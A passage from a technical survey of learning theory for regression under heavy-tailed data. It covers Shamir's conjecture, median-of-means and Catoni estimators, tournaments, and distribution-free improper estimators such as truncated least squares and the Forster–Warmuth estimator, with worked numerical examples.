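Shamir conjectured that constrained least squares attains this. The best earlier upper bound, from local Rademacher complexity, had an extra factor of d in the second term. Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy attribute that factor to contraction, since the largest possible error here is br + m.

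They refute the conjecture with a distribution for which r = m = 1 and b is of order √d. Shamir's lower bound is then of order d/n, but constrained least squares has excess risk of at least order d^(3/2)/n when d and n are large. For d = 10,000, the ratio of these two bounds is of order 100.

They found the distribution by studying their own upper bound, which uses the quadratic and multiplier terms instead of contraction. If Σ̂ is invertible, the bound is a constant times

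(1/n) E[ ξ² XᵀΣ̂⁻¹X ] + r²b² log(min(n, d))/n,

where X is one of the sample points and ξ its noise. The quantity XᵀΣ̂⁻¹X is n times the leverage of that point, and its mean is d. If the noise is independent of the features, the expectation factorises and the multiplier part is σ²d/n. If noise and leverage are large at the same points, it can be much bigger. Suppose, for instance, that a fraction 1/√d of the points has nearly all the leverage and nearly all the squared noise. On these points XᵀΣ̂⁻¹X averages d√d and ξ² averages σ²√d, so the expectation is about σ²d²/√d = σ²d^(3/2).

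In their distribution, most feature vectors are dense, with many non-zero coordinates, and a minority are sparse. The sparse vectors have high leverage, and least squares overfits the noise on them. The norm-equivalence constants of both the features and the noise grow in proportion to √d.

Norm equivalence with fixed constants, for both the features and the noise, rules out such examples and restores Shamir's rate up to logarithmic factors. For bounded features, it is also enough that the noise is independent of the features, or that it is sub-Gaussian with a scale comparable to its standard deviation. Mourtada's bound on the mean squared error given X serves the same purpose, because it prevents the noise from concentrating on high-leverage points. The √d loss is specific to the estimator, since a predictor outside the linear class attains dm²/n for every distribution of the features.

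## Replacing the average: median of means and related estimators (2011 to 2026)

For least squares with heavy-tailed noise, the high-probability bounds on the excess risk are of order σ²d/(nδ). The factor 1/δ cannot be removed by a better proof, as a regression with a single constant feature, X = 1, shows. The least-squares weight is then the average of the responses, and the excess risk is the squared error of this average. Take n = 1,000, and let each response be +1,000 or −1,000 with probability one in two million each, and 0 otherwise. The variance is 1. About one sample in a thousand contains a nonzero response, and its average misses the true mean by 1.0. This error equals Chebyshev's bound 1/√(nδ) for δ = 0.1%. For normal responses with the same variance and δ, the bound √(2 log(2/δ)/n) is 0.12.

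The remedy is to replace the average with an estimator that is nearly as accurate for any distribution with a finite variance as the average is for normal data. Statisticians have built learning procedures on such estimators since 2011.

### Estimating a single mean

Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be independent draws with unknown mean μ and variance v. An argument that Lugosi and Mendelson take from work by Devroye, Lerasle, Lugosi and Oliveira limits how accurate any estimator of μ can be. Suppose each draw is 0 with probability 1 − p, and otherwise equals c under one distribution and −c under another. If all n draws are 0, the sample does not distinguish the two distributions, so any estimate misses at least one of the means cp and −cp by cp or more. If p is chosen so that an all-zero sample has probability δ, and c so that the variance is v, then cp is at least √(v log(1/δ)/n). For v = 1, n = 1,000 and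 δ = 0.1%, no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.083 with probability above 99.9%.

Catoni's estimator, from 2012, comes close to this limit. The sample average is the number y that solves Σᵢ (Zᵢ − y) = 0. Catoni solves

Σᵢ ψ( α(Zᵢ − y) ) = 0, where ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x).

Near zero ψ(x) is almost equal to x, but for large x it grows only logarithmically. Since ψ(x) never exceeds log(1 + x + x²/2), the exponential of the sum has a finite mean whenever the variance is finite:

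E exp( Σᵢ ψ(α(Zᵢ − y)) ) ≤ ( 1 + α(μ − y) + α²(v + (μ − y)²)/2 )ⁿ.

By Markov's inequality, the sum is then negative with high probability for some y slightly above μ. The sum decreases as y grows, so the solution lies below that y. The same argument from the other side gives a lower limit. With the best choice of α, the error is at most

√( 2v log(2/δ) / (n − 2 log(2/δ)) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1% this is 0.124, almost the same as for the average of normal draws. In the opening example α is about 0.12. A response of 1,000 then enters the sum as 8.9 instead of 122 and moves the estimate by 0.07 instead of 1.0.

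The median of means is simpler. Split the sample into k blocks of m = n/k draws, average each block, and return the median of the k averages. A block average has variance v/m, so by Chebyshev's inequality it misses μ by more than 2√(v/m) with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss by more than this only if at least half of the block averages do. Because the blocks are independent, the number of bad blocks behaves at worst like a binomial variable with k trials and success probability 1/4. By Hoeffding's inequality, such a variable reaches k/2 with probability at most exp(−2k(1/4)²) = exp(−k/8). Setting k = 8 log(1/δ) gives an error of at most

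√( 32 v log(1/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For the same n and δ this is 0.47. An exact binomial calculation in place of Hoeffding's inequality shows that 40 blocks of 25 draws are enough, which lowers the bound to 0.40. In the opening example, a response of ±1,000 spoils one block and the median is still 0.

The table gives the guaranteed error for n = 1,000 and variance 1. The trimmed mean in the last row uses half of the sample to choose a lower and an upper cut-off. It then moves any value in the other half that falls outside the cut-offs to the nearer one, and averages that half.

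| Estimator | δ = 0.1% | δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Sample average, normal data | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Sample average, any data with variance 1 | 1.0 | 32 |
| Catoni's estimator | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Catoni's estimator, α chosen without δ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Median of means | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The bound for the trimmed mean has a far better dependence on δ than Chebyshev's bound for the plain average, but it is still worse at δ = 0.1%. At ordinary confidence levels, the constants matter as much as the rate, and they are harder to keep small in larger problems.

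The median of means also works when the variance is infinite. If the p-th central moment is at most v_p for some p between 1 and 2, its error is of order

( v_p^(1/(p−1)) log(1/δ) / n )^((p−1)/p),

and no estimator improves on this order. The one-sided bounds for heavy-tailed losses had the same exponent, but the median of means is accurate in both directions.

### Minimising a robust estimate of the risk

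The most direct way to use these estimators in learning is to substitute them for the average loss in ERM. *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses* (Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi, 2015) applies Catoni's estimator to the losses of each predictor and chooses the predictor with the lowest estimate. The excess risk is at most twice the largest estimation error in the class. If the class has N members and every loss has variance at most v, Catoni's bound, with δ replaced by δ/N, controls this error. With N = 1,000, v = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the excess risk is at most 0.10.

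Infinite classes are harder because the estimates for neighbouring predictors must also be close. In their first theorem, Brownlees and colleagues measure closeness partly by the largest difference between two losses over all possible data points. Zhang and Zhou (2018) point out in *ℓ1-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* that, for linear predictors, this difference is finite only if the features are bounded. The second theorem uses distances computed on the sample, but Zhang and Zhou note that for the squared loss the result again needs bounded features and no longer holds with high probability.

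With bounded features and the absolute loss, ordinary ERM already suffices. The losses of two linear predictors w and w′ at the same point differ by at most |⟨w − w′, X⟩|, so the size of the response cancels. Zhang and Zhou use this to prove an excess risk of order 1/√n for ERM with no assumption on the response at all. The robust estimate is useful here mainly when the features themselves have heavy tails, and for that case they propose to minimise

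(1/(nα)) Σᵢ ψ( α |Yᵢ − ⟨w, Xᵢ⟩| ).

This procedure requires only that the length of X and the errors of the linear predictors have finite second moments. Its excess risk is of order √(d log n/n) with high probability.

The earlier example had ten uncorrelated features of variance 1, noise of variance 1, weights of length at most 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%. Zhang and Zhou's bound on the excess risk in this example is about 0.93, whether the features are normal or have tail index 3. For normal features, Maurer and Pontil's inequality gave 4.3 for the gap between risk and average loss. Zhang and Zhou's bound is still uninformative at this sample size, because predicting zero for every point has an excess risk of only 0.33 when the data are normal.

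A separate estimate of each risk also limits the rate. Its error is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss, which does not shrink near the best predictor, so the excess risk falls like 1/√n at best. Audibert and Catoni had avoided this in 2011 by estimating differences between losses. In Zhang and Zhou's description, their estimator for ridge regression with penalty λ solves

min over w, max over u of λ(‖w‖² − ‖u‖²) + (1/(αn)) Σᵢ ψ( α(Yᵢ − ⟨w, Xᵢ⟩)² − α(Yᵢ − ⟨u, Xᵢ⟩)² ).

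The estimator compares each candidate w with the u that looks best against it. The ψ in this formula is constant beyond 1, so no data point can contribute more than log 2 to the sum. When w and u are close, the difference in their losses has a small variance, so the robust estimate of its mean is accurate. This gives an excess risk of order d/n with high probability, even if neither the features nor the responses have a finite moment generating function.

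### Choosing among block estimates

Hsu and Sabato (2013), in *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails*, keep ordinary least squares but run it separately on each of k blocks of data. The k weight vectors have no natural median, so Hsu and Sabato compute, for each vector, the radius of the smallest ball centered on it that contains more than half of all k vectors. They return the vector with the smallest radius.

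Suppose that more than half of the candidates lie within distance r of the true weights w*. Each of these has more than half of the candidates within 2r, so the chosen candidate has a radius of at most 2r. Its ball and the ball of radius r around w* each contain more than half of the candidates, so they share at least one. The chosen candidate is therefore at most 2r + r = 3r from w*.

In regression, the relevant distance between two weight vectors is the root mean square of ⟨w − w′, X⟩, which depends on the unknown distribution of the features. Hsu and Sabato therefore extend the selection rule to distances measured with error, as long as each measurement is accurate with high enough probability.

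On one block of m points, least squares has an excess risk of order σ²d/m with probability 3/4, by the results on heavy-tailed features. With k of order log(1/δ) blocks, most blocks succeed except with probability δ. Hsu and Sabato prove that if n is at least a constant times d log(1/δ), the risk is at most

σ² ( 1 + C d log(1/δ)/n ).

A sample of order d log(1/δ) is thus enough to come within a constant factor of the best possible risk, however small σ is. The features must have slightly more than four finite moments and the noise must satisfy a fourth-moment condition, but neither has to be bounded or sub-Gaussian. For d = 100 and δ = 0.1%, d log(1/δ) is 691, compared with d/δ = 100,000 in the bound for ERM.

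Hsu and Sabato report simulations in which their techniques outperform standard methods on heavy-tailed data. They add that, because of the constants, the improvement appears only when the user needs very high confidence. At moderate confidence, the loss from splitting the sample outweighs the benefit.

### Tournaments

The product d log(1/δ) is larger than necessary. For sub-Gaussian data, ERM achieves an excess risk of order σ²(d + log(1/δ))/n, and for d = 100 and δ = 0.1%, d + log(1/δ) is only 107. Lugosi and Mendelson reach this order under heavy tails by comparing predictors in pairs. Their procedure works for any closed convex class F. It needs a target accuracy r and divides the sample into three parts, each split into blocks.

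1. The first part serves to estimate distances. For each pair f and h, the procedure averages |f(X) − h(X)| in every block and takes the median. If the result is below a threshold proportional to r, the pair is too close for a reliable comparison.
2. On the second part, every pair that is far enough apart plays a match. The winner is the predictor with the lower average squared loss in a majority of blocks, and pairs that are too close draw. A predictor qualifies if it loses no match.
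3. On the third part, each qualifier f plays a home match against every other qualifier h. It wins if the block average of (h(X) − f(X))(f(X) − Y) is at least −c r² in a majority of blocks, for a suitable constant c. The procedure returns any qualifier that wins all its home matches.

With high probability f* qualifies, because it has the lowest risk and its matches are decided only against predictors that are far away. Any other qualifier h must have drawn with f*, so h lies within a constant times r of f*.

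Step 3 is necessary because a predictor h close to f* can still have a large excess risk, through the multiplier term 2 E (h(X) − f*(X))(f*(X) − Y). In a convex class this term is never negative, so f* wins its home matches. To see why every winner has a small excess risk, add the expected scores of the two home matches between h and f*:

E (h − f*)(f* − Y) + E (f* − h)(h − Y) = −‖h − f*‖².

If h wins its home match against f*, the second expectation on the left is at least of order −r². The first expectation is then at most of order r², and so is the excess risk of h.

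For linear regression with uncorrelated features of variance 1 and independent symmetric noise, the resulting weights are within Cσ√(d/n) of the true weights with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−cd). The features need norm equivalence only between the second moment and a moment of some order q > 2. Under the same assumptions, ERM is guaranteed to reach this accuracy only with constant probability. An estimator that combines these ideas with truncated predictions also removes the condition on the features, but its predictor is not linear.

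### All the means of a class at once

Tournaments are designed for the squared loss. Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, ask how many points it takes for the median of means to be within ε of the true mean for every function in a class simultaneously. When this holds for the losses of a set of predictors, the predictor that minimises the median of means has risk within 2ε of the best in the set.

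They assume that the p-th central moments of all the functions are at most v_p, for some p between 1 and 2. They also need a finite set of N representatives. For every function in the class, some representative must have nearly the same block averages, apart from an exceptional 0.32% of the blocks. The usual requirement is closeness on every possible sample, which often fails for unbounded functions because one extreme point can separate two neighbours. Here the few blocks with such points do no harm. The sample size is then of order

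( v_p/ε^p )^(1/(p−1)) ( log N + log(1/δ) ).

The first factor is the size of a block whose average is accurate with constant probability, and the second is the number of blocks.

The proof follows Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 argument, with block averages in place of single points. If the median fails for some function, at least half of its block averages are wrong. On a second, imaginary sample, almost all of its block averages are right. A third sample replaces the unknown mean. Replacing the function by its representative changes few blocks, so about 48% of the blocks are still wrong in the first sample and at most about 3% in the second. Because the two samples have the same distribution, we can swap corresponding blocks at random. For a single representative, such an imbalance has probability at most exp(−k/50), where k is the number of blocks. Summing this bound over the N representatives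 completes the proof.

In linear regression with weights of length at most B and a loss with slope at most L, the sample size is of order

ε^(−p/(p−1)) ( d log(BL/ε) + log(1/δ) ),

with the moments treated as constants. Up to the logarithm, the dependence on ε and δ for p = 2 is the same as that of ERM on sub-exponential data. A more general version covers every continuous loss. The printed theorem takes the features and the response to be independent, which would leave nothing to predict. However, the number of representatives depends only on the average sizes of X and Y, so the restriction looks unnecessary.

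The other application is k-means clustering, which represents data by a set of centres and uses the squared distance to the nearest centre as the loss. For q centres in d dimensions, with losses divided by a measure of their typical size and p = 2, Høgsgaard and Paudice need of order

( dq log q · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) ) / ε²

points, even if neither data nor centres are bounded. An earlier bound for plain averages has an additional factor 1/δ in front of dq log q and requires a finite fourth moment.

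Høgsgaard and Paudice prefer this approach to Rademacher complexity bounds, which they consider hard to make explicit for heavy-tailed regression. However, contraction already gives an explicit bound when the loss has bounded slope and the features have a finite second moment. Their result adds more for other continuous losses and for clustering.

The constants are too large for direct use. With p = 2, v₂ = 1 and ε = 0.1, each block must contain about 10 million points, and the theorem requires at least 7,002 blocks, for a total of 72 billion points. The theorem for regression requires about 490 trillion points at δ = 1%. For a single mean, the median of means needs only about 15,000 points for the same ε and δ. Høgsgaard and Paudice did not try to optimise the constants, and note that arguments of this kind often produce large ones. The rate is also the one for a general loss, so for the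 squared loss it is slower than the tournament's σ²d/n.

### Gaussian rates from rough knowledge of distances

For general convex classes, the accuracy of Lugosi and Mendelson's tournament depends on local Rademacher complexities, which heavy tails can increase. For sub-Gaussian data, Lecué and Mendelson's bound on ERM instead contains the Gaussian quantity G(s), which depends only on the distances between predictors. In *Do we really need the Rademacher complexities?*, Bartl and Mendelson (2026) prove that a suitable procedure attains the Gaussian bound under heavy tails too, if the learner roughly knows these distances.

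This knowledge is a distance oracle, a function that returns ‖f − h‖ up to a fixed factor η for any two predictors f and h. For linear predictors, a matrix that agrees with the feature covariance matrix up to a factor η² in every direction is enough. The oracle gives no information about the response. Bartl and Mendelson also assume L4–L2 norm equivalence for the differences between predictors and for the errors f(X) − Y.

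Let r* be the larger of the two Gaussian radii r_Q and r_M from the sub-Gaussian theorem. If r exceeds a constant times r*, and also a constant times a second radius λ*, the procedure returns a predictor f̂ with

‖f̂ − f*‖ ≤ r and R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ r²

with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−c n min(1, r²/σ²)). The constants depend only on η and the norm-equivalence constant. The radius λ* limits how many predictors at mutual distance r the class can contain, and it is usually at most a logarithmic factor larger than r*. All problems with the same distances and the same noise level therefore share one bound, whatever their tails. Bartl and Mendelson call this the first universality result for general convex learning problems.

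The proof relies on chaining, a technique that reaches each function h through a sequence of finer and finer approximations. The approximating set at level s has at most 2^(2^s) members, and h is a sum of links Δₛh between successive approximations. The learner needs the mean of ξh for all h at once, where ξ is an error f(X) − Y. By norm equivalence, the standard deviation of ξΔₛh is at most a constant times σ‖Δₛh‖ when f has a risk close to σ². With many links at level s, each estimate must have a failure probability of order exp(−2^s). For heavy-tailed data the plain average cannot provide this, but the median of means can, with an error of order

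σ ‖Δₛh‖ 2^(s/2) / √n.

The links at levels with 2^s above n are so short that omitting them adds no more error than the other levels contribute in total. By a theorem of Talagrand, the best approximating sets make the sum of 2^(s/2)‖Δₛh‖ over all levels at most a constant times G(r). The total error is then of order σG(r)/√n, which is below a small multiple of r² by the definition of r_M. The learner needs the distances between the functions to find good approximating sets, and the oracle's main purpose is to supply them.

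The procedure uses half of the sample to estimate each predictor's risk, to within 50% for risks above r². It takes the lowest estimate as a value for σ², so the user need not know the noise level, and discards predictors with much larger risks. It then uses the other half to estimate, by chaining, the difference in risk between each pair of remaining predictors. A predictor wins its home match if it is estimated to be better than its rival, or not much worse when the oracle places the two close together. Any predictor that wins all its home matches has the guaranteed accuracy.

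Bartl and Mendelson give an example in which the Rademacher complexity is much larger than its Gaussian counterpart. The class is the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the features are independent and symmetric with variance 1. Each feature usually has size close to 1, but with probability of order 1/d its size is of order d^(1/4). Each feature's fourth moment is then bounded, and norm equivalence holds with a constant independent of d. For the ℓ1 ball, the Rademacher complexity depends on the largest of the d coordinates of Σᵢ εᵢXᵢ. A sample contains nd feature values, so very likely at least one has size of order d^(1/4), and this single value determines the maximum. In the Gaussian version, the maximum grows only like √(n log d).

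For a fixed accuracy at constant noise, the Rademacher bound therefore requires a sample size of order at least d^(1/4), and the Gaussian bound requires one of order log d. With constants set to one, these sample sizes are 32 and 14 for a million features, and 1,000 and 28 for 10¹² features. The rates differ, but the gap is large only in extremely high dimension.

It is an open question whether the oracle is necessary. Bartl and Mendelson's bound matches the known lower bounds for many classes, sometimes up to a logarithmic factor, but for others a gap remains even when the data are normal.

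### Tuning and computation

Most of these estimators depend on δ, so changing the confidence level changes the estimate. This is unavoidable when only a finite variance is assumed. Lugosi and Mendelson prove it by comparing samples from two Poisson distributions, with means 1/n and c/n. Given that the draws add up to c, the two samples have the same distribution, so no estimator can tell them apart. Under the larger mean this total is common, so an estimator that is accurate at moderate confidence must usually return about c/n. Under the smaller mean, that estimate is much too large. The total c is rare in that case, but for suitable c its probability is still far greater than a very small δ, so the estimator fails too often for confidence 1 − δ.

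Assuming a finite third moment removes the problem, because a median of means with about √n blocks is then accurate for all δ down to exp(−c√n) at once. But on well-behaved data, a median of means with slightly fewer blocks has a large-sample variance π/2 times that of the average, so it needs 57% more data for the same precision.

Computation becomes difficult in several dimensions. Suppose we want the mean of a vector with d = 100 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1%. If the data are normal, their average has an error of at most 0.14. The geometric median of the block averages, the point with the smallest total distance to them, is easy to compute because it solves a convex problem. Its error is of order √(d log(1/δ)/n), and a closely related median has a proven error bound of 3.0 in this example.

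A tournament between candidate means improves the order of the error bound to √(d/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n). The original tournament is probably intractable, but Hopkins found a version that runs in polynomial time. Cherapanamjeri, Flammarion and Bartlett reduced the running time to order nd + d log²(1/δ) + log⁴(1/δ), which for these numbers is little more than the time needed to read the data. However, Lugosi and Mendelson's explicit bound for the original tournament is 96, and with their constants it does not fall below the simpler bound for any δ when d = 100. They chose these constants to keep the proof transparent.

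For learning procedures, the requirements are as follows.

| Procedure | What the user must supply | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising Catoni's estimate of the risk (Brownlees and colleagues) | a variance bound for the whole class; δ for the sharpest bound | generally a non-convex problem |
| Audibert and Catoni's min–max estimator | α and λ | expensive, according to Hsu and Sabato |
| Truncated absolute loss (Zhang and Zhou) | α, which depends on δ and the size of the class | non-convex, but a sum of quasiconvex functions |
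| Selection among block estimates (Hsu and Sabato) | δ | k least-squares fits and their mutual distances |
| Regression tournament (Lugosi and Mendelson) | r, the norm-equivalence constant and a bound on σ | comparison of all pairs in the class |
| Tournament with a distance oracle (Bartl and Mendelson) | r, the norm-equivalence constant, η and the oracle | not feasible, as its designers acknowledge |

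Brownlees and colleagues also report simulations of regression and clustering in which their method clearly improves on ERM for heavy-tailed data, so a method can be practical even if it involves a non-convex problem. For linear regression with heavy-tailed features and noise, Hsu and Sabato's procedure is the easiest in the table to run. With 56 blocks, it requires 56 ordinary least-squares fits and 1,540 pairwise distances. Ignoring constants, its bound is about 6.5 times the tournaments' bound for d = 100 and δ = 0.1%.

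## Guarantees with no condition on the features (2002 to 2022)

Nearly all the fast rates for regression so far depend on norm equivalence, the small-ball condition or something similar, with constants that can grow with d even when the features are bounded. Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Distribution-Free Robust Linear Regression*, asked whether a learner can do without any such condition and still predict about as well as the best linear function. They proved that this is possible if the response satisfies

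E[Y² | X = x] ≤ m² for every x,

and if the learner may return a predictor that is not linear.

The condition on the response holds whenever |Y| ≤ m, and it also allows noise whose moments above the second are all infinite. But it excludes the standard linear model with unbounded features. If Y = ⟨w, X⟩ + W, where the noise W is independent of X with mean zero and variance σ², then E[Y² | X] = ⟨w, X⟩² + σ², which has no upper limit. The results therefore suit responses that have a limit, such as exam scores or capped insurance payments, predicted from features of any size.

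### Why every linear answer can fail

Suppose a single feature X equals 1 with probability 1 − 1/n and a large number K with probability 1/n. The response is m when X = 1 and 0 when X = K. A sample of n points contains no K with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%. Least squares then fits the weight m and predicts Km at X = K, which adds K²m²/n to the risk. This is 100m² when n = 10,000 and K = 1,000, and it grows without limit as K increases. Predicting zero everywhere has a risk of at most m².

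Suppose we instead clip every prediction to the interval [−m, m]. If the response also lies in this interval, the error at K is at most 2m. The rare value then adds at most 4m²/n to the risk, or 0.0004m² here, however large K is.

Choosing the weight differently would not help. Set K = √(5n), which is about 224 for n = 10,000, and consider a second distribution in which X is always 1 and Y is always m. A sample without K looks the same under both distributions. Let w be the weight that some method returns for this sample.

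- If w < m/2, the excess risk under the second distribution is (m − w)², which is more than m²/4.
- If w ≥ m/2, the rare value adds at least K²m²/(4n) = 1.25m² to the risk under the first distribution. Zero weight has a risk below m² there, so the excess risk is again at least m²/4.

The excess risk of a linear predictor is never negative, so for one of the two distributions its average is at least 0.37 × m²/4, or about 0.09m². This holds at every sample size.

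Shamir (2014), in *The Sample Complexity of Learning Linear Predictors with the Squared Loss*, uses a similar pair of distributions in proving the lower bound that constrained least squares fails to attain. For features of length at most 1, responses with |Y| ≤ m and weights of length at most b, where b ≥ 2m, its full form at any sample size is a constant times

min( m², (b² + dm²)/n, bm/√n ).

If b has no limit, the bound reduces to m², which zero weights achieve without any data. Unlimited features have the same effect, because rb replaces b when features have length up to r. Shamir lists known algorithms that match the bound up to a logarithmic factor. One of them, the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster, does not predict linearly in the features, so it does not show that a linear predictor can attain the middle term.

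An estimator is proper if it always returns a member of the comparison class, here a linear function, and improper otherwise. Proper estimators fail in the example because the learner cannot determine the second moments of the features from the sample. The best weights are Σ⁻¹E[YX], where Σ = E XXᵀ, so a learner who knows Σ only has to estimate the mean of YX. Tsybakov's projection estimator replaces this mean with the sample average of YᵢXᵢ, and Mourtada and colleagues show that its average excess risk is at most m²d/n. With K = √(5n), the mean square of X is about 6, so on a sample without K the projection estimator returns the weight m/6, which is almost exactly the best one.

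### Two improper estimators

Without knowledge of Σ, the simplest remedy is to truncate the predictions of least squares. If ŵ denotes the least-squares weights (the shortest solution, if there are several), the truncated least-squares estimator predicts

ĝ_m(x) = max( −m, min( m, ⟨ŵ, x⟩ ) ).

Györfi, Kohler and colleagues (2002), in *A Distribution-Free Theory of Nonparametric Regression*, bounded its average excess risk by

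c m²d(log n + 1)/n + 7 ( R(f*) − R(f_reg) ),

where f_reg(x) = E[Y | X = x] is the best predictor of any kind. The second term does not shrink with n. Once the best linear function is worse than f_reg by m²/7, the bound exceeds m² and predicting zero has a better guarantee.

Forster and Warmuth (2002), in *Relative Expected Instantaneous Loss Bounds*, had an estimator without this defect. It uses the leverage that a new point x would have if it joined the sample,

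h(x) = xᵀ ( Σᵢ XᵢXᵢᵀ + xxᵀ )⁺ x,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse if one exists. The Forster–Warmuth estimator shrinks the prediction of least squares where the leverage is high:

ĝ_FW(x) = (1 − h(x))² ⟨ŵ, x⟩.

In the example with n = 10,000 and K = 1,000, a sample of ones gives h(1) = 0.0001 and h(K) = 0.99. The prediction at 1 barely changes, while the prediction at K falls from 1,000m to about 0.1m. When |Y| ≤ m, the average excess risk is at most 2m²d/(n + 1) for every distribution of the features. Forster and Warmuth could not prove a bound of this form for ordinary least squares, and the example shows that none exists.

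Mourtada and colleagues proved that truncated least squares is nearly as good. Under their condition on the response,

E R(ĝ_m) − R(f*) ≤ 8m²d/(n + 1),

without a logarithm or an approximation term. Their proof, like Forster and Warmuth's, draws n + 1 points and leaves each out in turn. Let eⱼ be the error at the j-th point when we fit least squares to the other n. If we fit all n + 1 points, the error there is (1 − hⱼ)eⱼ, where hⱼ is the leverage of the point. The full fit does at least as well on the sample as f*. The average excess risk is therefore at most the mean difference between the squared error at a left-out point and the squared error of the full fit at the same point.

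Since f_reg lies between −m and m, truncating the prediction at a left-out point can only reduce its expected squared error. After truncation this expected squared error is at most 4m². The difference at the j-th point is then at most

( 1 − (1 − hⱼ)² ) · 4m² ≤ 8m²hⱼ.

The average leverage is at most d/(n + 1), however large the features are.

Forster and Warmuth also show that no algorithm, linear or not, can guarantee much less than m²d/n for large n. With d = 10, m = 1 and n = 10,000, this lower limit is 0.001, the Forster–Warmuth bound is 0.002 and the bound for truncated least squares is 0.008. The constants in both upper bounds are far smaller than those in most theorems about heavy-tailed features. The Forster–Warmuth estimator can be computed without knowing m.

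### A small average with large failures

These bounds limit the average over samples, which can be misleading for both estimators. If K = √n in the same example, the best linear function has a weight of about m/2 and a risk of about m²/2, because no single weight fits both feature values. If the large value appears N times in the sample, the least-squares weight is about m/(N + 1). The table gives the resulting excess risks in units of m², for large n.

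| Large values in the sample (N) | Probability | Least squares | Truncated least squares | Forster–Warmuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The improper estimators often have lower risk than every linear function, because they can predict close to m at X = 1 and still limit the error at X = √n. But in the roughly 8% of samples with three or more large values, their excess risk is at least 0.06m². This probability does not fall as n grows, provided that K grows with it. Mourtada and colleagues use this family of distributions to prove that for every large n, both estimators can have an excess risk of order m² with constant probability, even if |Y| ≤ m.

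Markov's inequality would rule this out if the excess risk were never negative. That condition holds for a linear estimator, so if its average excess risk is m²d/n, its excess risk is at most m²d/(nδ) with probability 1 − δ. For truncated least squares in this example, the average excess risk is about −0.28m² despite the bad samples, because the good samples outweigh them.

The same problem affects other improper methods. Audibert had found a milder case in 2007, a method for combining finitely many predictors whose excess risk is of order 1/n on average but only 1/√n with high probability. In *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors*, Van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2023) mention a published high-probability guarantee for logistic regression that other researchers found to be wrong for this reason. Selecting among block estimates, as Hsu and Sabato do, does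 not solve the problem. It requires each block to succeed with constant probability, which a bound on the average does not guarantee for an improper method.

### A guarantee with high probability

Mourtada and colleagues therefore designed another improper estimator. For any chosen δ and any n ≥ d, its excess risk is at most

c m² ( d log(n/d) + log(1/δ) ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution of the features. It needs 3n points, divided into three equal parts, and works as follows.

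1. Truncate every linear function at −m and m. On the first part of the sample, choose a finite set of truncated functions such that every other one lies within an average absolute distance of md/n from a member of the set.
2. On the second part, compare the members in pairs by the median of means of the difference in their squared losses. Keep a function if it loses to no other by more than αD̂ + α², where D̂ is the root mean square distance between the two on the sample and α² is of the same order as the final bound.
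3. Form the midpoint (f + g)/2 of every pair of remaining functions. On the third part, compare all midpoints by the median of means again, and return the one whose worst comparison is best.

The finite set in step 1 has about exp(d log(n/d)) members, however large the features are. This is because a truncated function is approximately determined by the subsets of sample points where it exceeds each of several levels between −m and m, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis's result limits the number of such subsets.

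Step 2 uses the condition on the response. For two functions f and g that stay between −m and m, the difference in their squared losses has variance at most 16m²‖f − g‖². The median of means is therefore accurate when f and g are close, even if Y has heavy tails.

Step 3 is necessary because the average of two truncated linear functions is generally not a truncated linear function, so the class is not convex. Two functions that are far apart may then both survive step 2 with a risk noticeably above the minimum. In that case their midpoint is better than they are, since

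R((f + g)/2) = ½R(f) + ½R(g) − ¼‖f − g‖².

Let D be the largest distance between two survivors. Each survivor's risk exceeds the best in the finite set by at most 4αD + 5α². Taking the midpoint of two distant survivors lowers this bound by at least D²/16, and the final choice adds at most 2αD. The final excess risk is therefore at most 6αD + 5α² − D²/16, which is at most 149α² for any D. A large D does not weaken the bound, because the reduction from averaging grows as D² while the errors grow linearly in D.

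The theorem shows what is possible, but the procedure is not practical. With constants set to one, the finite set for d = 10 and n = 10,000 has 10³⁰ members. The theorem's statistical constants are also large. A version for choosing among given predictors skips the first step and replaces d log(n/d) with the logarithm of the number of predictors. For 1,000 predictors and δ = 1%, the bound with the proof's constants falls below m² only when each part has at least about 3.3 million points.

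### Why the response needs a limit, and why the price is m²

A limit on the overall mean square E Y² cannot replace the condition on E[Y² | X], as an example based on the necessity proof by Mourtada and colleagues shows. Let X equal 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, and let Y = √n X or Y = −√n X, where the learner does not know the sign. Then E Y² = 1 and a linear function predicts Y without error. But about 37% of samples contain only zeros and give no information about the sign. After such a sample, any predictor, linear or not, has a squared error of at least n at X = 1 for one of the two signs. Its risk is then at least 1, which is the risk of always predicting zero without using any data.

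The general result covers responses that are an exact function of X, with E Y² ≤ 1 and a largest absolute value of m ≥ 1. For δ > exp(−n), Mourtada and colleagues construct a distribution of the features for which any estimator has, for one of two opposite signs of the response,

R(ĝ) ≥ min( m² log(1/δ)/(4n), 1 )

with probability at least δ. This remains true if the estimator may use the distribution of X. In d dimensions, a similar construction replaces log(1/δ) by d + log(1/δ).

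The noise level σ is zero in these examples, yet the unavoidable error is of order m²/n. Conditions such as norm equivalence ensure that a large enough sample covers every direction well, so the error of least squares comes only from the noise. Without such a condition, a direction can be so rare that the sample misses it, and the resulting error depends on the size of the response there.

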